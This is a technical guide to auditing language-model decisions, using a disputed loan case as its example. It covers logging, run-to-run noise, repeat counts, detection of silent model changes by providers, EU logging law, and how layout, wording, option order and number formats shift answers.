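When a model produced no reasoning trace, an auditor could once infer that it had reached its answer by a simple process. Suppose a model correctly answered a competition problem that takes a strong student 40 minutes, and the provider's records showed no hidden reasoning. If models could rarely solve problems that take more than six minutes without writing out their reasoning, it was more likely that the model had memorised the answer or found a lucky shortcut. With Astra, it is also plausible that the network calculated the answer internally. The older inference is still somewhat useful for tasks where a model is known to be weak without written reasoning, as Astra is on KenKen, and for problems that would take a person days.

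None of this supports the vendor's claim about grams, because evidence that a model can do a calculation silently isn't evidence that it did so on a particular occasion. Converting 1 kg to 1,000 g takes a person a few seconds, so the model could easily do it without writing it down. It could just as easily use the shortcut of ranking kilograms above grams.

An auditor can test whether a model could plausibly have calculated the disputed answer without writing down its reasoning. The auditor writes about 50 new versions of the question with different numbers, so that a memorised answer won't help, and asks for the answer alone. Replies with visible working or a reasoning-token count above zero don't count as bare answers, but the auditor should report how many there were, because they may well come from the harder versions. If all 50 replies are bare and each question has four options, guessing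 would get 20 or more right less than 2% of the time. A score well above 20 shows that the model can beat chance on such questions without visible reasoning, though a shortcut may still explain it. A low score is harder to interpret, since the instruction to answer at once may itself have lowered it.

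## Recording outputs and measuring how much they vary by themselves

An auditor can write new versions of a disputed prompt only if someone saved the original, and the user may have typed only a small part of it. When a loan officer asks a model whether to approve an application, the lender's software may add two pages of lending rules, the applicant's file and documents from a database. Any of these can change the answer, so a log of only the officer's question does little to help explain a rejection.

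### What to record

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Complete prompt, including system instructions and retrieved documents | Send the same input again, or change one part of it |
| Exact model version | Test the right model |
| Temperature, reasoning setting and other sampling settings | Repeat the query under the same conditions |
| Raw response, before any software processes it | Tell the model's errors from those of the software that extracts the answer |
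| Output probabilities, if offered | See how close the runner-up came |
| Token counts | Look for withheld reasoning |
| Stop reason | Tell a finished reply from one that hit a length limit |
| Tool calls and their results | Find figures that came from a search or a calculator |
| Time | Match the answer to a known fault or model change |

System instructions are the standing text that a firm puts before the user's message. Auditors need to record the exact model version because a general model name can point to different versions in different months. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI also offers a "seed" field and a "system fingerprint" to help developers track changes in its outputs. Some fields will be unavailable, such as temperature and output probabilities for GPT-6 Astra. Auditors should mark these as unavailable in the log, because a blank could also mean that nobody saved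 the value.

Even a complete log covers only the customer's side, so it doesn't show what else the provider's server was processing, which filters or instructions the provider added, or what any withheld reasoning contained. It also doesn't identify the procedure that produced an answer, since the two exact ways of comparing integers would leave identical logs.

### Why identical inputs give different answers

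At temperature 1, a model that usually answers "Paris" occasionally answers "Lyon". At temperature zero, answers to the same input often still vary between runs, even though the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is rounded away, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A forward pass contains very many such sums.

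A server processes several customers' requests together, as a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. This changes the order in which numbers are added, so how busy the server is affects the rounding in everybody's answers. The effect on a token's score is tiny, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one comes first, and all the later text then follows from a different word. Engineers often blamed parallel hardware instead, on the theory that processors finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time.

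The lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This software is slower. On a smaller model, a test load took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for another serving system, with up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. Only whoever runs the server can turn on such a mode, so auditors can use it if they host an open model but not if they query a commercial service.

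Some answers are much more exposed to this than others. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters alongside varying numbers of other requests and tracked the probability of each candidate token. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 moved much less. The formula that turns scores into probabilities suggests why. At temperature 1, if a token has probability p and its score shifts by a small amount δ, its probability changes by about

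p(1 − p) × δ

which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 but only 0.01δ at p = 0.99. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run with its probabilities might therefore be enough to estimate how unstable an answer is. That's a good reason to log probabilities where a provider offers them. Without them, an auditor has to repeat the query.

### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how often the answer changes when the same input is sent again. An auditor needs to know it before running any perturbation test. If the answer also changes when the postcode stays the same, then a different answer after changing the postcode is little evidence that the postcode caused it.

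1. Decide what counts as the same answer. This is easy for multiple-choice questions, where, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out, the answer is a single letter. For a loan decision it might be "approve", "reject" or "anything else", with refusals in the last group.
2. Send the logged input again, with the logged settings, as a new conversation each time.
3. Spread the repeats over different hours and days, since server load varies. If a perturbation test will follow, alternate the original and changed versions. A provider may alter the model while the auditor is still collecting replies, a problem that *You've Changed* (2025) raises, and alternating stops such a change from affecting only one version.
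4. Count the replies that differ from the disputed answer, and report the count together with the highest rate it leaves plausible.

The last step matters most when nothing differs. Suppose the model rejects the application again in 20 repeats out of 20. If d is the true rate at which a repeat would give some other answer, and the repeats are independent, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n repeats is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

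d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20 this limit is 13.9%, so 20 identical answers are compatible with a model that would approve the same application about one time in seven. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 identical answers, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300, as in the warehouse check. If 2 of the 20 repeats differ, the observed rate is 10% but the limit is about 28%.

A before-and-after comparison is noisier than an auditor might expect from these figures, because both runs can vary. If the model rejects an application 90% of the time and approves it 10% of the time, two identical submissions will get different decisions in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. An auditor who submits the application once, then again with a different postcode, will see the decision change 18% of the time even if the postcode has no effect.

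In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. With altered inputs, the figures were 57% and 27%. The alterations don't account for all of the 57%, since a good part of that variety appears without them. These percentages count different texts, but most of the wording stayed the same. The average overlap in words between exact repeats was 0.89 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.97 for llama3.1-8b, on a scale where 1 means the same set of words. An auditor who counts different decisions instead of different texts will probably find less variation between exact repeats.

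The variation isn't always low, however. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test questions changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

### How many repeats an effect needs

Twenty repeats may be plenty for one question and hopeless for another. It depends on how small an effect the auditor wants to be able to detect. Let p₁ be the approval rate with the original postcode and p₂ the rate with the new one. A standard approximation for the number of repeats of each version is

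n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and asking for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Approval rate, original postcode | Approval rate, new postcode | Repeats of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 47 |
| 5% | 15% | 138 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 20% | 30% | 291 |

Halving the difference to be detected from ten percentage points to five roughly triples the number of repeats needed. A noisier starting point also requires more repeats, so detecting a ten-point difference takes 138 from a base of 5% and 291 from a base of 20%. The auditor should fix the number of repeats in advance, because stopping as soon as a difference looks convincing makes false alarms more likely.

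These repeats can show that the postcode affected the model's decisions on this one application. Finding out whether it matters for other applicants requires testing more applications, because even 10,000 repeats of this one wouldn't show that.

### When the model changes before the audit

Repeated queries also measure only the model that is running now. If the provider has changed it since the disputed answer, an auditor could measure the noise floor perfectly and still learn little about the version that rejected the loan. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of Grok with modified system instructions. Providers may also substitute a compressed version of a model to save money, or change the hardware it runs on.

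An auditor can look for such changes by comparing two sets of outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to a commercial service and to a reference copy of the model, then measured how much the replies differed. An auditor can use a permutation test to judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. This means pooling all the replies, randomly splitting them into two groups many times, and counting how often the groups differ by at least as much as the original sets did. With about 10 replies per prompt, the method detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave replies with a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta had released.

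*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that a difference in serving software alone can produce false results, so the 11 providers weren't necessarily cheating. It also found that a provider could hide a substitute model by using it for only some replies. When a fifth of the replies came from the substitute, the test flagged a difference about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports better detection of such mixtures, but its method needs a trusted copy of the model with access to its scores, which no outside auditor has for a closed model like Astra or Claude.

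The alternative is to compare a service with its own past. In their 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the log probabilities of the first token of the reply. They averaged each candidate token's log probability over a batch of requests, then computed

S = (1/m) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

where m is the number of candidate tokens and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are token i's averages in the earlier and later batches. Averaging removes much of the rounding noise. In laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost 14 cents a year, against $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

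Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes across 189 services. Nobody has confirmed them. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it made changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23% of the services available to the researchers through the OpenRouter gateway returned log probabilities.

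Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model without needing its token probabilities. They send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep the few that produce more than one answer, because the top tokens for those prompts are nearly tied. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the model starts giving the same answer every time. One such prompt isn't enough, since an unchanged model with an even tie between two tokens gives three identical replies by chance in 2 × (½)³ = 25% of cases. The chance of this happening on five independent prompts at once is about 1 in 1,000.

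In a 23-day trial on 53 services, with five prompts for nearly all of them, this method found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI had announced one of them in its public changelog, saying it would redirect requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Another entry in that changelog may explain two more. The method failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was hidden too. It would presumably fail on GPT-6 Astra for the same reason, so an auditor would have to compare whole replies instead.

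As temperature approaches zero, sensitivity to small changes in the model grows without limit for prompts whose top answers are tied and disappears for prompts with one clear winner. Most disputed questions are probably of the second kind. A model could keep answering "Paris" through a dozen updates, so an unchanged answer is poor evidence that the model hasn't changed. A firm that wants to detect changes should send a fixed set of prompts of the first kind every day, starting before anyone complains, because an auditor who starts afterwards has no earlier replies to compare with.

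### Legal duties and privacy

The EU's AI Act will require some logging for high-risk systems, which include those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers (Article 19) and organisations using the systems (Article 26) must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties do not apply yet, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027, which covers credit scoring, and 2 August 2028.

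Article 12 states what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and supporting monitoring after release, but lists the fields they must contain only for remote biometric identification. A lender could arguably comply by recording only times, user names and error codes, which wouldn't let an auditor repeat any decision. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, by the lawyer Gauci (2026), explains that providers must also collect and analyse performance data after release, but warns that many of the methods they would need are still developing.

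He bases that warning on a report from NIST, the US standards institute. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists problems with monitoring but imposes no duties. The problems include a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods, the difficulty of detecting gradual changes in performance, and logs scattered across many machines. One workshop participant called measuring and recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". A noise floor is one such measurement, and it takes few resources to obtain.

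Fuller logs also contain more personal data. A complete loan prompt includes the applicant's name, income and address, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that firms may be unable to share such records legally without consent. Removing these details protects the applicant, but without the postcode, for example, nobody can test whether it affected the answer. Replacing it with an invented one changes the prompt, which may change the answer.

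Time limits cause a similar problem, because an applicant who complains in the seventh month may find that the lender has lawfully deleted the record. Keeping everything for years would solve that, but the lender would then be storing the personal data of thousands of people who never complain. It would be more proportionate to keep complete prompts for a limited period, keep any that are the subject of a complaint for longer, and run the repeats straight away, while the same model is probably still in service. The lender could also keep a SHA-256 fingerprint of each prompt after deleting the text. If the applicant or a branch office still had a copy, an auditor could use the fingerprint to check that the copy was exactly what the model received. The fingerprint would still need protection, because anyone holding it could test guesses about the prompt against it.

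Who can read the logs matters, as does how long they are kept. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) find that access to technical information such as logs gives auditors better assurance but increases the security risk. The options they list for managing that risk include tiered access, secure rooms and time limits. Logs of the daily test prompts need far less protection. Replies to the letter "x" contain nobody's personal data, so a firm can keep them for as long as it likes.

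## Changing layout and wording while keeping the meaning

Once an auditor knows how often the loan decision changes when the input stays the same, they can change something that shouldn't matter. Suppose the lender's software presents each applicant's file as a table, with one line for income, one for debts and so on. The auditor can rewrite each table as a paragraph containing the same facts. If more decisions change than the noise floor would explain, the model's decisions depend partly on layout.

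### Testing without an answer key

A loan application has no official right answer, so the auditor can't check the model's decision against one. Software engineers have long had the same problem. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234 to twenty decimal places, but the sines of x and π − x must be equal, so the tester can run the program on both and compare the results. Engineers call this metamorphic testing, which means checking how outputs relate to each other instead of checking each one against a known answer.

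Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the idea to language software in a method called CheckList. An invariance test makes a change to the input that should not affect the output. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. They tried both on commercial services that rate how positive a text is, using tweets sent to airlines. Swapping one place name for another, such as "Cuba" for "Canada", changed the rating in 7.0% of tests of Microsoft's service, 14.8% of tests of Amazon's and 20.8% of tests of Google's. Adding an insult such as "You are lame." made the rating clearly more positive in 34.6% of tests of Google's service. Those services date from 2019, so the failure rates are out of date, but auditors still use both kinds of test.

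For the loan model, turning the table into a paragraph is an invariance test, and raising the applicant's income is a directional test, because a higher income shouldn't make approval less likely. Neither test requires anyone to decide whether the applicant deserves the loan, but a model that rejects everybody passes both.

### The procedure

1. Write down the feature to change and what would count as an effect. "Layout" is too vague. "A table with one field per line, against a paragraph with the same fields in the same order" is specific enough.
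2. Write the variants, changing nothing else.
3. Check that they mean the same. One way is to show both versions to someone who doesn't know which is the original and ask whether any fact, instruction or emphasis differs.
4. Send the original and the variant in pairs, close together in time and with the same settings. Send the original a second time as well, to measure the noise floor on the same items.
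5. Sort the replies by meaning, so that "3" and "three" count as the same answer.
6. Compare the number of answers that changed with the noise floor.
7. Correct for the number of variants, and report every variant tried.

Suppose an auditor tests a warehouse's model on 200 stock comparisons with known answers, first in the original layout and then in a variant.

| | Right in variant | Wrong in variant |
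|---|---|---|
| Right in original | 150 | 18 |
| Wrong in original | 6 | 26 |

Accuracy falls from 84% to 78%, but 24 items, or 12%, changed between right and wrong. The drop is only 6 points because some of those changes cancel out. With 12 changes in each direction, accuracy wouldn't have moved. For this reason, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, count items instead of comparing averages. For this variant, 9% of items went from right to wrong (the lose rate), 3% went from wrong to right (the win rate), and 88% stayed right or stayed wrong (the robustness rate).

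The McNemar test judges whether the drop in accuracy could be chance. It uses only the 24 items that changed. If the layout had no effect on accuracy, each of those items would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a fair coin. The exact version of the test adds up the chances of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6:

p = 2 × Σₖ₌₀⁶ C(24, k) / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.023

A split this uneven would therefore occur by chance about 2% of the time. An auditor who forgot the pairing and compared 84% with 78% as separate samples would get a p-value of about 0.13 and probably dismiss the effect.

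The McNemar test can miss a layout that changes many answers equally in both directions, so the procedure also runs the original a second time. If 8 items changed between the two runs of the original, and 3 of those also changed in the variant, then 5 items changed only on the repeat and 21 only in the variant. The same coin-toss calculation gives p ≈ 0.0025, so the new layout changes more answers than resending the old one.

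These figures assume that the auditor tried one variant. With ten harmless variants and independent tests, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The result of 0.023 would pass if the auditor had tried two variants (threshold 0.025) but not if they had tried three (threshold 0.017).

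For a single disputed answer there are no 200 items, so the auditor repeats both versions many times, as with the change of postcode.

### Checking that the meaning is the same

The third step is often the hardest. Changing a colon to a dash preserves the meaning of most prompts, but changing "must" to "should" in a lending rule changes the policy.

Yang and colleagues altered documents that a model uses to answer questions, then used a second model to check that the meaning had not changed. The second model judged whether the original and altered texts each implied the other, and the researchers discarded any pair that failed in either direction. They also confirmed that the correct answer still appeared word for word, since a rewrite can turn "President Roosevelt" into "Roosevelt" and make a right answer look wrong. One of their changes added a date to each document. They note that a date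 can be a legitimate reason for a different answer when a question depends on time.

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) produces paraphrases by translating a prompt through several very different languages and back into English. The paraphrases vary naturally, but translation can drop a "not" or soften a condition, so an auditor should still read them.

Small differences in emphasis can change a model's answer. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes giving models the same table of gene measurements with two similarly worded requests for a ranked list of 20 genes. Depending on the model, the two lists were nearly identical or had very few genes in common. Each request gave highly stable lists when repeated, so the low variation between repeats would have made the answers look more dependable than they were. But the requests stressed slightly different priorities,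 and part of the difference between the lists may have been a sensible response to that.

Changing the type of question alters the task more than changing its layout does. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) compares the same questions in multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in and open-ended form. Random guessing averages 25% with four options and 50% on true/false, so accuracy can differ between these forms even if the model's knowledge is the same. Changing the form can also make the model start or stop writing out its reasoning, so an auditor should compare the reasoning-token counts for the original and the variant.

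### Large effects in older models, and a dispute about scoring

The best-known measurements come from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which changed only the capitals, spacing, punctuation and option numbering in prompts for 53 classification tasks. Each prompt included at least one solved example. The spread for a task is the accuracy in the best format minus the accuracy in the worst. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the spread reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

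FormatSpread searches for the best and worst formats without running every format on every item. It uses half its evaluations to look for the best format and half to look for the worst, testing more items in formats that look extreme so far. It needs only a model's outputs, so it works with black-box access. On GPT-3.5, a search of 320 formats cost less than $10 per task on average and found a median spread of 6.4 points between the best and worst formats, with a maximum of 56. A spread is hard to interpret without the number of formats tested, because adding formats can increase the spread but not reduce it. Going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points for about 17% of tasks.

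Sclar and colleagues found that no format was best for every model. When they made two small format changes in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, which is what would happen if the three accuracies were in random order. So an auditor who has tested two layouts can't assume that a layout between them will give a result between theirs.

Wording also had large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this work, including a study by Mizrahi and colleagues with 6.5 million test items. In that study, paraphrasing the instructions changed how 20 models ranked. Another study found a 45-point gap between the best and worst wording for Llama-2-70B-chat.

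Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. A common method compares the probabilities of the option labels instead of reading the model's reply. A change of template can change the result of that comparison even when the model would have written the right answer. They tested seven models with 12 templates. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when scored by label probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the replies by their meaning, the standard deviation was half a point.

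This is a serious objection to the older figures, since Sclar and colleagues also mostly used probability scoring, and it supports sorting replies by meaning before comparing them. But Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 300 questions, and the verdict was the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was 52%. They consider this effect minimal, which is reasonable for a benchmark average but less reassuring to someone whose loan depends on one answer. Some of those changes may also be random variation, even with greedy decoding.

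Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between the solved examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst characters was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o had the largest gap, from 79% with "@" to 33% with "?", but the question mark was an outlier. GPT-4o averaged 69% across all 30 characters and about 71% across the other 29, with a standard deviation of roughly 6 points among those 29.

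A reader could take a question mark between examples as part of a question, so it may not be a neutral separator. Telling the model which character separated the examples often helped, and raised Llama-3.1-70B's average on a test of common sense from 52% to 78%. So the character may have mattered partly because it made it unclear where one example ended and the next began. The effect also depends on the test. On the school science questions, the same model had a spread of less than 3 points.

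### The order of the options

Option order is worth testing separately because a model's preference for one position can look like knowledge. For example, a model that knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions and picks A for the rest scores 70% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions, 100% if they are all at A, and 60% if they are all at D.

An auditor can rotate the options so that the right answer appears once in each of the four positions, and count a question as correct only if the model gets it right all four times. The imaginary model then scores 60%, which matches the share of questions it can actually answer. A model guessing at random would pass only one question in 256. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) uses rotation to control for option order while testing 48 other formats for questions about images.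 *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) keeps the original order and changes only the wording of the questions. Either design works, but an auditor who changes wording and order together can't tell which change affected the answers.

Layout and wording can also interact. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of items using 50 different prompts. The models favored the first item more strongly when the prompt used decisive or judgmental words than when it used aesthetic or psychological ones. An auditor who finds no order effect with one wording should repeat the test with others.

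Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for system instructions that appear unrelated to the questions but still steer the answers. A language model wrote candidate instructions, and each new round started from the best ones. With the instructions they found, Qwen3.5-27B chose option A on 99.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% with a direct instruction to choose the first answer.

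This shows that apparently irrelevant text can outweigh the content of a question, but an auditor shouldn't assume that ordinary text does so. The researchers searched for extreme cases, and their search for option A used themes of coming first, which are related to choosing the first option. In a separate test, instructions that raised accuracy for one model and benchmark mostly worked poorly on others. The researchers tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters.

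### How far current models are affected

There is little evidence on recent commercial models. The most direct comes from *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a single-author paper that has not been peer reviewed. Eliav generated a reference book about 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could have seen the facts in training. He then asked five models for facts from extracts of different lengths. He formatted each extract as plain text, prose, a table or Markdown (a simple markup that uses symbols for headings and bold type).

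With extracts of up to about 64,000 tokens, every model found 98% to 100% of the facts in every format. Differences appeared only in longer ones:

| Model and nominal length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 82% | 38% | 87% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 95% | 85% | 97% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 67% | 87% | 67% | 82% |

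Plain text was the worst format in the first two rows and the best in the third. Gemini 3.5 Flash varied by only 5 to 7 points at the two longest lengths. Each percentage comes from 20 questions asked three times, so Sonnet's 20-point gap in the last row could come from as few as four questions. Haiku's gap is much harder to attribute to chance. Sonnet's wrong answers in Markdown at that length were also mostly refusals that cited too little information. An auditor should count refusals separately, because a format that causes more refusals raises a different problem from one that causes a model to misread facts.

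Eliav also moved a block of 160 rules from the system instructions to the user's message. Claude Haiku then followed 6.6 percentage points more of the rules, Gemini Flash followed 8.7 points fewer, and Sonnet 5 showed no clear change. An auditor who recreates a loan prompt by pasting the lender's rules and the application into one message may therefore change the decision by moving the rules.

Layout seems to matter less for recent models on short, clear tasks than the 2023 figures suggest. However, looking up a stated fact, as in Eliav's tests, is easy. Layout probably has more effect on borderline loan applications, where approval and rejection are nearly tied. Neither Eliav nor Su and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so an auditor of those models has to measure the effect directly.

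### What a layout effect shows

Suppose an auditor submits a strong and a weak loan application many times each, in both layouts, and gets these approval rates:

| | Table | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Strong application | 90% | 70% |
| Weak application | 30% | 10% |

If the differences exceed chance, the decision depends partly on layout, which is irrelevant to the application's merits, because the same applicant does 20 points worse when the application is written as a paragraph. The model also responds to the content, since the strong application does 60 points better than the weak one in either layout. The auditor can learn this only by changing the application as well as the layout.

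The model may misread figures when they aren't on separate lines, or it may read them correctly but have learned from its training text that tidy files tend to belong to approved applicants. Either process could produce the four numbers in the table, so the table doesn't show which one ran. Finding no layout effect wouldn't identify the process either, because a model that treats the number with more digits as larger can give the same wrong answers in every layout.

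Kunievsky and Evans offer a way to put these influences on one scale. They divide the variation in a model's answers into a part due to what the prompt asks for, a part due to how it is worded, and a part that remains when the same prompt is repeated. Treating the two applications as different requests, with approval as 1 and rejection as 0, the approval rates above give

0.25 (total) = 0.09 (application) + 0.01 (layout) + 0.15 (repetition)

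Layout accounts for only 4% of the variation, even though it lowers each applicant's chance of approval by 20 percentage points. Reporting only the 4% makes the effect sound trivial, so the report should include the approval rates too.

If the lender puts every application through the same template, layout doesn't put any applicant at a disadvantage to another, but redesigning the template could still change who gets a loan. If branches format files differently, applicants with identical finances already have different chances of approval.

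### No prompt is neutral

For a disputed decision, the natural baseline for these tests is the prompt that the lender actually sent. This largely answers the objection that, because a table is as much a choice of layout as a paragraph, a 20-point gap between their approval rates doesn't show which rate is the "real" one. Sclar and colleagues likewise accept that a single format can be enough for someone building a system around it.

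The objection is stronger when an auditor makes a general claim, such as "this model approves 50% of applications like these". *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) gives an example from research on models' internal activations. Two published studies had conflicting results on whether a signal that separates prompts that announce a test from those that don't gets stronger or weaker in larger models. Noël reproduced both results with one experimental design by changing only the prompt. He concludes that varying the prompts can repair such a measurement, but collecting more test items can't.

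The arithmetic is simple. Let σₚ be how much accuracy varies between reasonable prompts and σᵢ how much results vary between items. With k prompts and n different items for each, the standard error of the average is about

√(σₚ² / k + σᵢ² / (k × n))

If σₚ is 5 percentage points and σᵢ is 40, the right value for a model that gets about 80% of items correct, then one prompt with 1,000 items gives a standard error of 5.2 points. Increasing the number of items to 10,000 only lowers it to 5.0. Using ten prompts with 100 items each lowers it to 2.0 with just 1,000 queries in total.

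The formula assumes that the auditor draws the prompts at random from all reasonable ones, but nobody has a list of those. A lender's logs are a good substitute when loan officers type their own questions, because the auditor can sample wordings that people used. Without logs, the auditor should publish every prompt and its result, so that a critic can object to particular wordings and see how much the average depends on them.

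## Changing digits, notation and units

Software can write the same number in a loan file in several ways. An income of 48000 may appear as 48,000, 48 000 or 4.8 × 10⁴, and an interest rate of 5% as 0.05 or 1/20. When an auditor rewords a lending rule, someone has to judge whether the meaning has changed. But an auditor who rewrites a number can usually confirm by arithmetic that its value is the same, and so can write hundreds of equivalent inputs with the same right answer. The model, however, receives only the tokens that spell each number, and those change with the notation.

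### How a number becomes tokens

Models split numbers into tokens in two main ways. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) lists Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen among the families that give each digit its own token. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 also have single tokens for longer numbers, typically up to 999. Gemma therefore splits "347" into three tokens, while Llama 3 uses one.

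Numbers above 999 need several tokens in both groups, and it matters where they are split. A model that groups digits in threes from the left splits 12345 into "123" and "45", and 6789 into "678" and "9". The first token represents hundreds in one number and tens in the other, so the network has to line them up before it can add. With commas, as in 12,345 and 6,789, the tokens before the comma both represent thousands and the tokens after it both hold the last three digits. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested this on OpenAI's models of the time. With eight solved examples in the prompt, adding commas raised accuracy on arithmetic from 75.6% to 97.8%. Those models are long out of date, but the result is a reason for auditors to test whether adding commas changes a model's answer.

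The split also affects how much of the answer the model must produce in each forward pass. Asked for 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens must produce all of "578" in one pass, whereas Gemma 2 produces "5" first and the other digits in later passes. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) concludes that the two kinds of model learn fundamentally different tasks. The first digit can still depend on the rest, as in 347 + 253, where it is 6 only because of two carries. The auditor sees just a three-digit number from either model.

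Digit count can be a clue to which number is larger. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that going from 99 to 100 adds a token in Gemma and Qwen but not in Llama 3. In Gemma and Qwen, a whole number with more tokens is larger, so the models might easily learn to treat any number with more digits as larger. A tokenizer with three-digit tokens could encourage a different mistake, because it splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and the part after the point looks exactly like the number eleven. Neither observation shows that tokenization causes a particular mistake in a particular model.

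How numbers are split can also affect how a model represents them internally. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared two ways of splitting numbers into tokens for models learning six-digit addition. With three-digit tokens, researchers could work out from the model's internal values each number's remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10, but they couldn't when most six-digit numbers were single tokens.

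### Separators, decimal marks and scripts

In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) took 336 addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems and rewrote the numbers in six regional formats. They fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of format from the effects of operation, number of digits and prompt style. The table converts their results into odds and shows the accuracy those odds would imply for a task on which the first format gives 90% accuracy.

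| Format | Odds of a right answer, relative to the first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 922,436.38 | 1 | 90% |
| 922 436.38 | 0.37 | 77% |
| 922'436,38 | 0.28 | 71% |
| 9,22,436.38 (Indian grouping) | 0.26 | 70% |
| 922 436,38 | 0.23 | 68% |
| 922.436,38 | 0.10 | 48% |

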